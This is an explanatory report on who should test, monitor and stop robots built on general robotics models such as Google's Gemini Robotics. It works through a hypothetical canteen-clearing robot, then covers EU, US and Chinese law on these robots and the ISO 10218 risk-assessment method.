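# Who should test, monitor and stop robots built on a general robotics model

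## How a general robotics model becomes a working robot

A general robotics model is an AI model that can reason about or control many kinds of robot across many tasks, and that one company supplies for others to build on. Most robots at work today repeat a sequence that an engineer programmed for one machine and one job. A general model uses the robot's camera images and an instruction in plain language to produce suitable steps or movements, even in situations nobody programmed it for. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced its Gemini Robotics family of these models in March 2025 and a second generation in July 2026.

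Other companies build on these models, so several firms contribute to each finished robot. When a robot injures someone, it can be hard to determine which firm should have tested for that hazard, noticed the warning signs in earlier incidents, or been able to stop the robot.

Suppose a small company builds a robot to clear tables in a staff canteen. It pays for access to a reasoning model that runs on the supplier's servers. A second model runs on the robot and turns camera images into arm movements. The company trains this model further on about 200 demonstrations, in which an employee steers the robot's arms to pick up plates, mugs and cutlery. The body, a two-armed machine on wheels, comes from a robot manufacturer. A catering firm buys the finished product and runs it at lunchtime among people carrying trays. The hazards are ordinary, such as a knife under a napkin, a mug of hot coffee,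 or somebody stepping backwards without looking.

Four parties share the work. The model provider trains and supplies the general robotics model. The robot maker builds the machine and its low-level controllers, the software that drives the motors. The application developer, in this case the small company, combines the model, the robot and its own software into a product for a particular use. This role is called the integrator in robot standards. The operator is the organisation or household that runs the finished robot, here the catering firm. An organisation in this role is a deployer under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

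One company can hold several of these roles. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays on running production lines in Hungary and Germany. Google was the model provider, Apptronik the robot maker and Mercedes-Benz the operator, and Infobae mentions no separate application developer. Companies of that size, working together on a pilot, can agree among themselves who monitors what, whereas the canteen developer may never speak to anyone at the model provider.

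The usual figures on robots do not show how many run on a general model. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, with more in China than anywhere else, but most are single-purpose units that paint cars or assemble circuit boards. It also reports that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and forecasts shipments of about 82,000 in 2026. Those figures class robots by shape. A humanoid may run on a general model, on its manufacturer's own program or under remote control, while the canteen robot would not be counted because it has wheels.

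The number of companies with access is a better clue to the scale. Google DeepMind works with more than 100 selected testers, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, an Italian trade report. Rachman and two colleagues call the more versatile AI robots "glitchy", and one of them, Brady, is credited on Gemini Robotics 2, so the criticism comes partly from an insider. Most robots built on general models are probably still in trials.

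### From an instruction to a movement

In the canteen robot, as in Google's own designs, control passes down through four layers. The top layer is the embodied reasoning model, which interprets the scene, plans steps and calls other software to carry them out. Google's current one is Gemini Robotics ER 2. It accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

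The model produces text, which cannot move an arm, so the developer has to connect the model to the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how this works. The developer first declares the robot's abilities as "tools", which are functions that the model may call. In the canteen, these might be "drive to table" and "pick up", each with a blank for the table or object. The model receives live video and a request, then returns text that names a tool and fills in the blank. The developer's program reads the text and runs the function. The model then uses the video that follows to judge whether the step worked and select the next one.

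A tool can be almost any software. In a demonstration with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, ER 2 fetched a snack by calling the robot's own functions for navigating and moving its arm. Hansen and Xu also report tests in which the executing layer was a model on a real robot, a model in simulation, or a person controlling the robot remotely. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studies such combinations, which researchers call "hierarchical VLA agents".

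The planner is still imprecise at judging progress and timing. When Google tested ER 2 on sorting video frames into five bands of task progress, it was right 57.4% of the time. In a test of identifying when an event happens, such as a cup becoming full, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That error hardly matters for checking whether a table is clear, but a person at walking pace covers more than a metre in that time, which is a reason not to rely on the planner alone when somebody crosses the robot's path.

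The vision-language-action model, or VLA, sits below the planner and turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Given the text "Pick up the mug", the VLA produces a stream of actions, such as target positions for the arm and gripper, and corrects them as new images come in. It learns this largely from recorded examples of robots doing things. Developers then adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training the supplied model further on their own examples. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the smallest VLA in Google's family can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The canteen developer's 200 demonstrations are therefore a realistic number, but they are few enough that a steak knife lying under a napkin might not appear in any of them.

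A VLA's performance depends heavily on the task, even when the robot's body stays the same. Innovation Post lists Google's results for Gemini Robotics 2 on the Apollo humanoid. With one make of hand, the robot picked objects off a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and off the floor in 45.7%. With another make, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

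Google has since replaced that VLA with Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced on 10 November 2026. According to company figures reported by Infobae, the new model's success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task, and it achieved a 96% success rate in the Mercedes-Benz pilot. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said the remaining 4% gap would be difficult to close, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

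A robot with a high success rate can still make many mistakes if it repeats an action all day. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. If the canteen robot matched the factory's 96% and lifted 1,000 items over lunch, it would mishandle 40. Most of those mistakes would be minor, such as a fork left on the table or a plate set down crookedly, but a few might involve hot tea.

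The robot maker's low-level controllers then convert each target position into motor commands, many times a second, and keep every joint within its limits of speed and travel. Robotics and Automation News (2025) described the same handover, from the model to "low-level safety-critical controllers", when Google released its first VLA for running on the robot itself. Such a controller can block a movement that would overstrain the robot's elbow, but it normally has no information about what the gripper holds, so it will carry out the same swing with a full mug as with an empty one.

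The last layer consists of safety-rated functions in the hardware, which are built and certified to have a stated, very low rate of failure. Examples are the red emergency-stop button and a laser scanner that halts the machine when anything enters a zone around it. Engineers keep these functions separate from the AI so that they still work when a model is wrong.

ER 2 can do something that looks similar. Hansen and Xu found that it halted a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada calls stopping for people a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that work beside humans. But a feature can do well in tests without having a certified failure rate. Google DeepMind's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes the corresponding feature of an earlier version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

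Neither the laser scanner nor the reasoning model fully covers the canteen's hazards. The scanner will reliably detect a person's legs, but it cannot tell a knife from a spoon. The model may well recognise the knife, but nobody has certified how often it will fail to. Low speed and limited force make a bump from an empty gripper tolerable, but they protect people much less when the gripper is holding a knife.

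### What the provider keeps after supplying the model

Google has competitors at the VLA layer. *Embodied-Harness* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, cites π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, SmolVLA from the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the open-source model OpenVLA. General-purpose models may become competitors too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) examines whether OpenAI's flagship model can control robots. If it can, a company could become the provider of a general robotics model without intending to sell one.

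These models reach developers in three ways, each of which gives the provider a different degree of control. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and the robot sends it data over a network. Any developer who accepts Google's terms of use can use ER 2 this way. The provider receives every request, which can include video of the room. It can also change the model, refuse a request, close an account or retire a version. In the summer of 2026, Google told developers that it would shut down the previous planner, ER 1.6, at the end of August, The Gadgeteer reported. The replacement had appeared on 30 July. Developers could switch by changing one line of their program, but those who had tested a robot with the old planner had about a month to repeat the tests with the new one.

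A developer can host a model and still limit who uses it. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which slightly delays its commands, and UA.News reports that Google has supplied it only to partners such as Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics.

A provider can instead deliver a model that runs on the robot's own computer. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is for robots that must work without a network connection, and Google restricts it to trusted testers, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*. The provider still chooses its customers and can offer them updates. But once the model is on the robot, the provider learns what the robot does only if the software sends logs back or a contract requires the customer to share them. It can shut the model off remotely only if someone has built in a way to do so.

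Some models, such as OpenVLA, have open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers the model acquired in training and use them to run, copy and alter it. The provider of such a model can still attach a licence, publish warnings and release a better version, but it has no list of the robots that use the model and cannot recall the copies.

The canteen robot uses two of these forms. Its planner is hosted, so the provider could in principle see the lunch tables through the robot's cameras, and could change the planner overnight. The fine-tuned VLA runs on the robot, and the provider has probably never seen that version. If the developer had started from OpenVLA, the people who trained it would not know about the canteen.

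### Evaluation, monitoring and stopping

Evaluation is testing before release, or after a change, to learn how a model or robot behaves. A chatbot's provider can ask many thousands of questions of the same system that the public will use, and read the answers. A robot's behaviour also depends on its body, its hands, the floor and the lighting, and a model provider cannot try every combination. Google DeepMind warns prospective users that it has not tested its models on every make or model of robot. Its tests of the on-robot VLA mainly concerned standing two-armed machines, and did not cover the risks of mobile platforms such as the canteen robot (Google DeepMind, 2026). Physical trials are also slow and sometimes break crockery, so developers do part of the work in simulation.

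Monitoring means watching robots in use, through sensors, logs and incident reports. For a hosted chatbot, the record of the conversation contains nearly everything the system did. A robot's planner, however, may log that it placed a mug on a trolley but not that it spilled tea on someone. To learn what happened, an investigator would want the camera images, the joint positions and forces, and that person's account. Different parties are likely to hold this evidence, and the camera images also show diners who never agreed to use the product.

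Stopping covers both halting one robot that is going wrong and withdrawing a faulty model or product wherever it is in use. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the provider can cut off the reply or block the account, and the system then does nothing more. Infobae notes that a robot tricked into misbehaving performs a physical act, rather than giving an improper answer as a chatbot would. A moving robot has weight and speed, and it may be holding something. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid can make it fall over, and a gripper that opens when the power fails will drop a mug of coffee. A robot therefore needs a safe state to stop in, which may mean lowering the mug first, and it often has to reach that state in a fraction of a second.

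That leaves little time for a message to travel to a distant server and back. If the model provider shut off the canteen robot's planner while the robot was holding a knife, the VLA on board might still finish the movement it had begun. The application developer's software determines whether the robot would then freeze, put the knife down or wait for another instruction.

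## What the law now requires of each party

The European Union has no law specifically for robots that run on a general robotics model, but three broader laws apply to the canteen robot. The AI Act covers AI models and the systems built from them, the Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, and the Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people injured by defective products. Before an accident, the company that sells the finished robot under its own name, here the small application developer, has nearly all the duties to test, monitor and correct it. The model provider has to give the developer some documentation at most. After an accident, the injured person may be able to claim compensation from either company.

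The laws take effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| Date | What applies from then | Whom it mainly binds |
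|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: information duties for general-purpose AI models | Model provider |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after that date | Makers of products and components |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive of 2006 | Company that sells the finished machine |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as some biometric identification | Provider and deployer of the AI system |
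| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices, with parallel rules for machinery | Maker of the product |

Without the Omnibus, the last two dates would have been August 2026 and August 2027.

### What a model provider must tell developers

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must write documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. It must cover, among other things, the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, the form of its inputs and outputs, and how it works with other software and hardware. The provider must also record how it evaluated the model and what the results were, but it has to give the results only to the authorities, on request. Article 53 does not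 require the provider to test the model on any robot.

Under the working test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is "general-purpose" if its provider used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and the model can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Google's planner, ER 2, produces text. Its training probably passed the threshold, because it is a model of the Gemini family. If so, Google must give the canteen developer the Article 53 documentation.

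A VLA that produces only target positions for an arm and gripper fails the output part of the test, however much computing went into it. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the test is only indicative, and that a model can fall inside or outside the definition depending on whether it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines do not define. The guidelines' examples of models likely to fall outside have one defined task, such as forecasting the weather.

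The Act's definition refers to a wide range of distinct tasks, which favours including a broad VLA that can clear tables, fold shirts and unscrew light bulbs. But the Commission chose language and images as its markers of generality, and a VLA's provider can fairly argue that movement is neither. A VLA that also writes out its next step in words would meet the output criterion. Article 53 probably does not currently apply to one that only moves the arm, though no court has ruled on this. It would be odd if the provider of the planner, which can only write text, had to tell the developer about its limits while the provider of the model that moves the knife did not.

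Fine-tuning the model on two hundred demonstrations does not shift this duty to the canteen developer, because it takes far too little computing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original.

Providers of open-weight models under a free licence do not have to write the Article 53 documentation, unless the model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Models with systemic risk include the largest chatbot models, and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A developer who uses a company's flagship chatbot model as a robot's planner may therefore be building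 on a more closely supervised model than one who picks a model made for robots. But systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as loss of control over a model, so a provider could meet all these duties without considering the risks of using a robot in a particular workplace, such as a canteen.

### The supply-chain duty that misses machinery

Article 25 of the AI Act, which seems at first to be the rule the canteen developer needs, sets out what suppliers owe to the company responsible for a high-risk AI system. The Omnibus extended the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the supplier's worldwide turnover. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described a provisional deal that included both changes.

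The amended wording treats suppliers of systems and suppliers of models differently (the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* has the full text). In the Act, a system is a working application and a model is a trained component inside one.

Under paragraph 2, a company whose AI system somebody else turns into a high-risk one must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the company has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Paragraph 4 covers anyone who supplies a part of a high-risk system, and since July it has expressly named AI models. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, had already interpreted the older wording to include them. Supplier and customer must agree in writing what information,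 technical access and help the customer needs to comply with the Act. Paragraph 4 has no exception for a supplier that forbids high-risk use.

A ban in the terms of use can release the supplier of a system, but not the supplier of a model. Even for systems, a ban may not achieve much if the company's own advertising contradicts it. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that a disclaimer will not keep a system out of the high-risk class when marketing or examples encourage high-risk uses. That reading concerns how authorities classify a system, but a supplier that publishes videos of its software running robots among people would struggle to argue that it had "clearly specified" the opposite.

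Paragraph 4 exempts tools and components that their makers publish under a free licence, unless they are general-purpose models. An open VLA such as OpenVLA is exempt if it is not a general-purpose model. Otherwise, its makers would need written agreements with every company that downloads it for a high-risk system, and it is hard to see how they would get them all.

None of this applies to the canteen robot. The Omnibus, which extended the duty to model suppliers, also moved machinery, and so most robots, to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 25 is not one of them. Article 25 doesn't cover AI that is not high-risk either, so it doesn't apply to the canteen robot however its AI is classified.

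The stated reason was to avoid duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the move as a shift to sector-specific rules. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must match the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list does not include Article 25 of the AI Act. The Commission could still try to add a duty on suppliers, but it would have to put it in an annex about the design and construction of machines, which is poorly suited to binding a company that doesn't make them.

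Article 25 still matters for some robots. Toy and surgical robots come under product laws that remain in Section A, and a security robot that identifies people by their faces may fall under Annex III. The canteen developer, however, will have to get what it needs from Google by contract. A small customer that accepts standard terms for a hosted model has little chance of changing them.

### The company that sells the robot

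The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, puts the main duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes a machine, or has one made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A company that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer. The canteen developer is the manufacturer here because it sells the finished robot under its own brand. If the catering firm had bought the parts and assembled the robot itself, it would be the manufacturer.

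The robot maker's duties depend on what it sold. The Regulation defines partly completed machinery as an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself and is only meant to be built into something else. Its supplier provides assembly instructions and a declaration of which requirements the part already meets, and the company that completes the machine assesses the whole. A two-armed base sold without a particular use in mind plausibly belongs in this category. But a machine that lacks only the software for an application its maker foresaw counts as complete, and the robot maker must assess it. A general-purpose humanoid fits neither description well, because its selling point is that it isn't limited to one specific application.

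The manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole machine, including how its parts interact. It must also consider software updates it foresees at the time of sale and any risks from behaviour designed to change over the machine's life. The Regulation gives this job to the manufacturer alone because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail. That reason is sound for a company that designs a press or a saw, but the canteen developer knows only its 200 demonstrations well and almost nothing about how Google trained the planner.

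The Regulation requires the developer to build in safeguards for monitoring and stopping a robot. A machine normally needs an emergency stop. If a machine's behaviour can evolve and software performs a safety function in it, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that those records are kept for a year. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A mobile machine that works without constant human control needs, where relevant, a function that lets a supervisor receive information and stop it remotely. Once robots are in use, the developer must investigate complaints where the risk justifies it, fix or recall unsafe machines, and tell the authorities when one of its products presents a risk.

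Detailed standards for learned software in machines are still scarce. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until official ones appear, manufacturers who want to limit their liability must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and keep up with the state of the science. The Omnibus helps a little by allowing manufacturers of high-risk AI machinery to use standards written for the AI Act until the machinery sector has its own.

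The Regulation has no general exemption for trials. It excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, but this does not cover trials in a staff canteen at lunchtime or on a running production line.

### When the software changes after sale

A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine already on the market takes over the manufacturer's duties and must assess the changed machine again. A physical or digital change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk. The change must also make it necessary either to add guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or to take extra measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

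That last condition, the need for new guards or added structural strength, suits physical changes such as fitting a bigger motor to a lathe, but it is a poor fit for a change of AI model. Suppose the developer replaces one planner with the next, as Google required its customers to do in the summer of 2026, and the new planner mistakes knives for spoons more often. The risk has increased, but the obvious remedy is better instructions or more training, which involves no new guard or stronger frame. Under the Regulation's wording, the swap is therefore probably not a substantial modification, even if nobody foresaw it.

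The developer may well have foreseen a planner update. A careful manufacturer will list such updates in its original risk assessment, but it then has to judge the risks of a planner it has not seen.

The Regulation places the duty on the person who carries out the modification. If the planner is hosted, that person could also be the model provider, which can alter a thousand robots in one night from its own servers. If such a change were substantial, the provider would, on a literal reading, become the manufacturer of every one of those robots. Probably no one intended this result, and the Regulation has no specific rule for the situation.

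### When a learned function needs an outside examiner

Most manufacturers of machinery may assess their own products, but a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a member state, must examine certain dangerous categories. From January 2027 these include safety components, and systems built into machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". When such a system is built into a machine, the notified body examines only that system.

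"Self-evolving" does not describe the models in the canteen well, because their internal numbers stay fixed once training ends. The term could be read narrowly, so that only software that keeps learning in use needs the examination, or more widely, to include any software whose behaviour came from training data. A cautious developer would assume the wider reading until the Commission or a court decides.

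This rule also controls whether the robot's AI is high-risk under the AI Act. To qualify, the AI must be a safety component of the product or a regulated product itself, and the law must treat that product as one that requires outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply both conditions. They came out in May, before the Omnibus, and are not binding.

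The canteen robot's AI, a VLA that handles steak knives among diners, probably qualifies as a safety component because a malfunction would endanger people. The draft's clearest machinery example of a safety component is a camera system that detects a person in a robot's work area and triggers a safe stop. But software with no protective purpose also counts if its failure would endanger people. The draft's examples are a lift-door controller and a farm sprayer that might not allow for people nearby. The Omnibus kept this second criterion. It excludes software that serves only automation or convenience, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

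The developer's choice of safety system affects whether the robot needs outside assessment. If the developer relies on a certified laser scanner to stop the robot when anyone comes close, and not on the planner's tendency to pause for people, then no learned system performs a safety function and the robot is in none of the dangerous categories. The developer may assess it alone, and the AI is not high-risk. But if the developer adds a learned camera system that recognises knives and slows the arm when the gripper holds one, a notified body must examine that system because it is there to prevent injury, at least on the wider reading of "self-evolving". The high-risk requirements of 2028 then follow.

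The second robot is probably safer, because a scanner cannot recognise a knife, but it faces stricter legal requirements. The rule is sensible in that an unchecked safety function can give false confidence. But the law requires an outside check of learned software meant to protect people, while letting developers assess learned software that might hurt people without one.

Robots for the home may face even fewer checks. The Machinery Regulation does not cover household appliances that come under the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment. If authorities treated a wheeled tidying robot with Wi-Fi as such an appliance, the radio equipment law would apply to it. The European Commission notes in its draft that manufacturers may assess safety themselves under that law, without having to follow any set standard. An outside check of the robot's radio signals would not make its AI high-risk,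 because assessments unrelated to health and safety do not count under the Omnibus. Regulators have not yet decided whether a machine with two strong arms is a household appliance.

### Incident reports and the operator's duties

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider usually has 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. This duty will apply to machinery in 2028 through the Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation, and only for high-risk AI. It would not cover the version of the canteen robot that relies on a laser scanner. That version's developer would still have to tell the authorities about a robot that presents a risk, but no rule would require it to tell Google.

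The catering firm's duties come mostly from workplace law. EU directives require an employer to choose suitable equipment, keep it in good order, inspect it where safety depends on how it was set up, and train the staff who use it. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, among other things, to monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend its use when something looks wrong. Those duties do not apply to machinery either, and the Omnibus does not require the Commission to copy them. A family with a robot in the kitchen has no comparable duties.

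### Who pays after an injury

Member states had to write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies market after that date. An injured person needs to prove only that the product was defective, that harm occurred, and that the defect caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

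The Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, however the customer receives it. It does not name models separately, but a model inside a robot's software is almost certainly a software component. The definition of a component also includes digital services that the product needs to work, which closely fits a hosted planner.

If a canteen robot scalds a diner, the diner can claim from the developer as the maker of the whole product. The diner can also claim from the robot maker or the model provider if that company's component was defective and made the robot defective. Each liable company owes the full amount, and the companies divide it among themselves afterwards. No contract between them can reduce what the diner can claim.

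A component maker is not liable if the defect lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions that the product's maker gave it. A model provider might use this defence if it has warned developers about the model's limits, as Google did when it said that an earlier model's stopping feature was not safety-rated. If a developer reads such a warning but leaves out the laser scanner and relies on the planner instead, the provider can argue that the defect lies in the robot's design rather than in the model.

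A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect by showing that it probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, if the cause was within its control. Control includes changes by others that the manufacturer authorised or agreed to. If a new hosted planner makes the robot dangerous, the developer that agreed to receive updates may be liable along with the provider that supplied it.

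The law also helps the injured person prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose relevant records, without which a diner with a burnt hand would have no practical way to find out what the planner detected. If the company refuses, the court may presume a defect. It may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

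The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is still liable for defects in the software. If the canteen developer had started from a VLA released by a university group, the diner could claim against the developer, but not the researchers, for a fault in the model. The exemption is harder to apply to an open model from a business, because a company can give a model away and still be supplying it commercially.

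The Directive does not cover the catering firm, whose liability for careless use depends on national law. The Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### United States

American law assigns fewer duties in advance. An article on Mondaq by a product-liability litigator claims that no coherent US framework governs humanoids in the home. The claim is fair if it refers only to rules written for such robots, but older general statutes do apply.

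The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The federal regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on this general duty and on its rules for guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24. The Act does not bind a company merely because it supplied the robot or the model.

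The Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers of consumer products to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Commission can seek a recall, but it does not approve products before sale. The Act's definition of a consumer product includes component parts, so a model supplier might conceivably have to report too, though nobody appears to have tested that reading.

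State law governs compensation. The litigator on Mondaq lists three kinds of claim: the design was unreasonably dangerous, the individual unit had a manufacturing fault, or the company failed to warn. The litigator doubts whether a robot that keeps learning after sale has a fixed "design" for a court to judge. This is less of a problem for models like those in the canteen, because each version is fixed and an expert can test the one that was running if the logs identify it. Failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring. The litigator's example is 1X Technologies' NEO, a home robot that works by itself 60–70% of the time and otherwise relies on a remote worker who can see into the house.

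Many courts follow the rule on component suppliers in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective. This second ground seems to pose little risk to a provider that offers a planner to anyone on standard terms, but more to one whose engineers spend months adapting a model to a partner's humanoid.

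In the chatbot case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue product-liability claims over the Character.AI app after her son's suicide. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as a component supplier, because the mother alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge.

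### China

China builds a large share of the world's robots, and so far it has approached humanoids mainly through industrial policy and standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a development plan for humanoids in 2023 and later set up a committee to write standards for humanoids and embodied AI. In early 2026 the committee issued a framework for those standards, with safety and ethics as one branch. The framework lists the standards to be written but places no obligations on model providers or robot makers. Most Chinese national standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

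China's binding rules are general ones. Under the Civil Code, a person injured by a defective product can claim from either the producer or the seller, and a company that discovers a defect after sale must warn customers or recall the product if necessary. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services that produce text, images, audio, video and other content for the public. As in Europe, a planner that writes text is closer to that description than a VLA that only moves an arm.

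## The case for placing the duties on the application developer

Under European law, the company that sells the finished robot already has most of the duties that apply before an accident. Defenders of this arrangement argue that it would be right even if the model provider were richer and more expert. A general robotics model has no weight, speed or sharp edges until somebody connects it to a machine, so testers can show only that a particular robot is safe doing known work in a known place, not that the model is safe by itself. The company that assembles the robot should therefore test it and monitor it in use.

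In the canteen, the danger depends on how sharp the knives are, how hot the coffee is, how fast the arm swings and how much room there is between the tables. Google knew none of this when it trained the planner. The application developer can learn all of it by visiting at lunchtime, and can then reduce the danger by slowing the arm, asking the caterer to put lids on the coffee, or starting the robot only after the diners have left. A model provider that noticed the same hazards could improve the model or issue a warning, but it could not change the canteen itself.

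A similar argument supports having the developer monitor the robot. Suppose the log shows that the arm stopped 14 times during lunch. The cause may be a fault, or the laser scanner may have responded correctly to a queue at the till. The developer is well placed to tell which, because it knows the room and decided what the robot was for.

### Where the view comes from

Industrial robotics has long divided safety work between the robot maker and the application developer, known as the integrator. The main international safety standard, ISO 10218, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 is for the robot maker and treats the robot as partly completed machinery. Part 2 is for the integrator, which turns the robot into a complete machine for a specific application. The application includes the objects the robot handles, its task program and the equipment around it.

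ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 2 that the sources of danger are often unique to each application. Two robots may do the same kind of job but pose very different levels of risk if one handles small hot metal bolts and the other handles large boxes of paper tissues.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", which sellers use for arms designed to work beside people without a fence. ISO holds that only an application can be developed and checked as collaborative. An arm that can harmlessly pass someone a sponge could injure them when passing a scalpel. Defenders of the developer's duty apply the same reasoning to AI models. They argue that if a robot arm cannot be safe around people in every application, a model that might control any arm certainly cannot be.

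The United States follows the same division. Its standard for industrial robots, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of ISO 10218 in full, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025). The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025) dates the standard's publication to September 2025. The American standard adds a third part, written with input from Canadian experts, which ANSI describes as guidance for users of robot cells. The standard is voluntary, though a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

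### The integrator's risk assessment

The procedure is easiest to follow in a factory. Suppose the canteen developer bolts the same two arms to a bench, where they sort steak knives and forks into boxes beside a human packer. As the integrator, the developer would take roughly the following steps, which combine Part 2 with the general method for machinery in another standard, ISO 12100.

The integrator first sets the limits of the application: which objects the arms handle, how far they reach, who works nearby and for how long. The limits must also allow for misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee. For example, a packer who is behind schedule will probably reach across to free a jammed fork without stopping the arm.

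Next, the integrator lists the hazards in every task, including cleaning and repair. Because the packer shares the space with the robot, the integrator must separately consider how each moving part might touch her. The gripper might press her hand against the bench, the robot's elbow might hit her shoulder, or a knife might reach her face when she bends down.

The integrator then estimates each risk from the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. These judgements also determine how reliable each safety function must be. Engineers grade reliability on five performance levels, from a to e. At level d, the second strictest, a function must fail dangerously less than once per million hours on average, or about 114 years of continuous running.

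The integrator then reduces the risks in a set order. It first removes hazards by design where it can, for example by having the knives arrive with their blades in card sleeves. Next, it adds protective devices for the remaining hazards, and it uses warnings and training only for the risks that are still left.

One protective method, speed and separation monitoring, keeps a minimum distance between the arm and the packer. This distance is the sum of how far each could travel before the arm stops, plus a margin for measurement errors. Suppose the packer walks at 1.6 metres per second, the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm, moving towards her at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to brake. She covers 64 centimetres and the arm about 13, so the arm must begin to stop when she is at least 77 centimetres away, plus the margin. If the scanner and controller took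 a full second to react, the distance would grow to about 2.7 metres, which would make it hard for the packer and the arm to share a bench.

The other common method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure anyone. It works for a padded gripper but not for a bare steak knife, so this integrator needs the card sleeves, the minimum distance or both.

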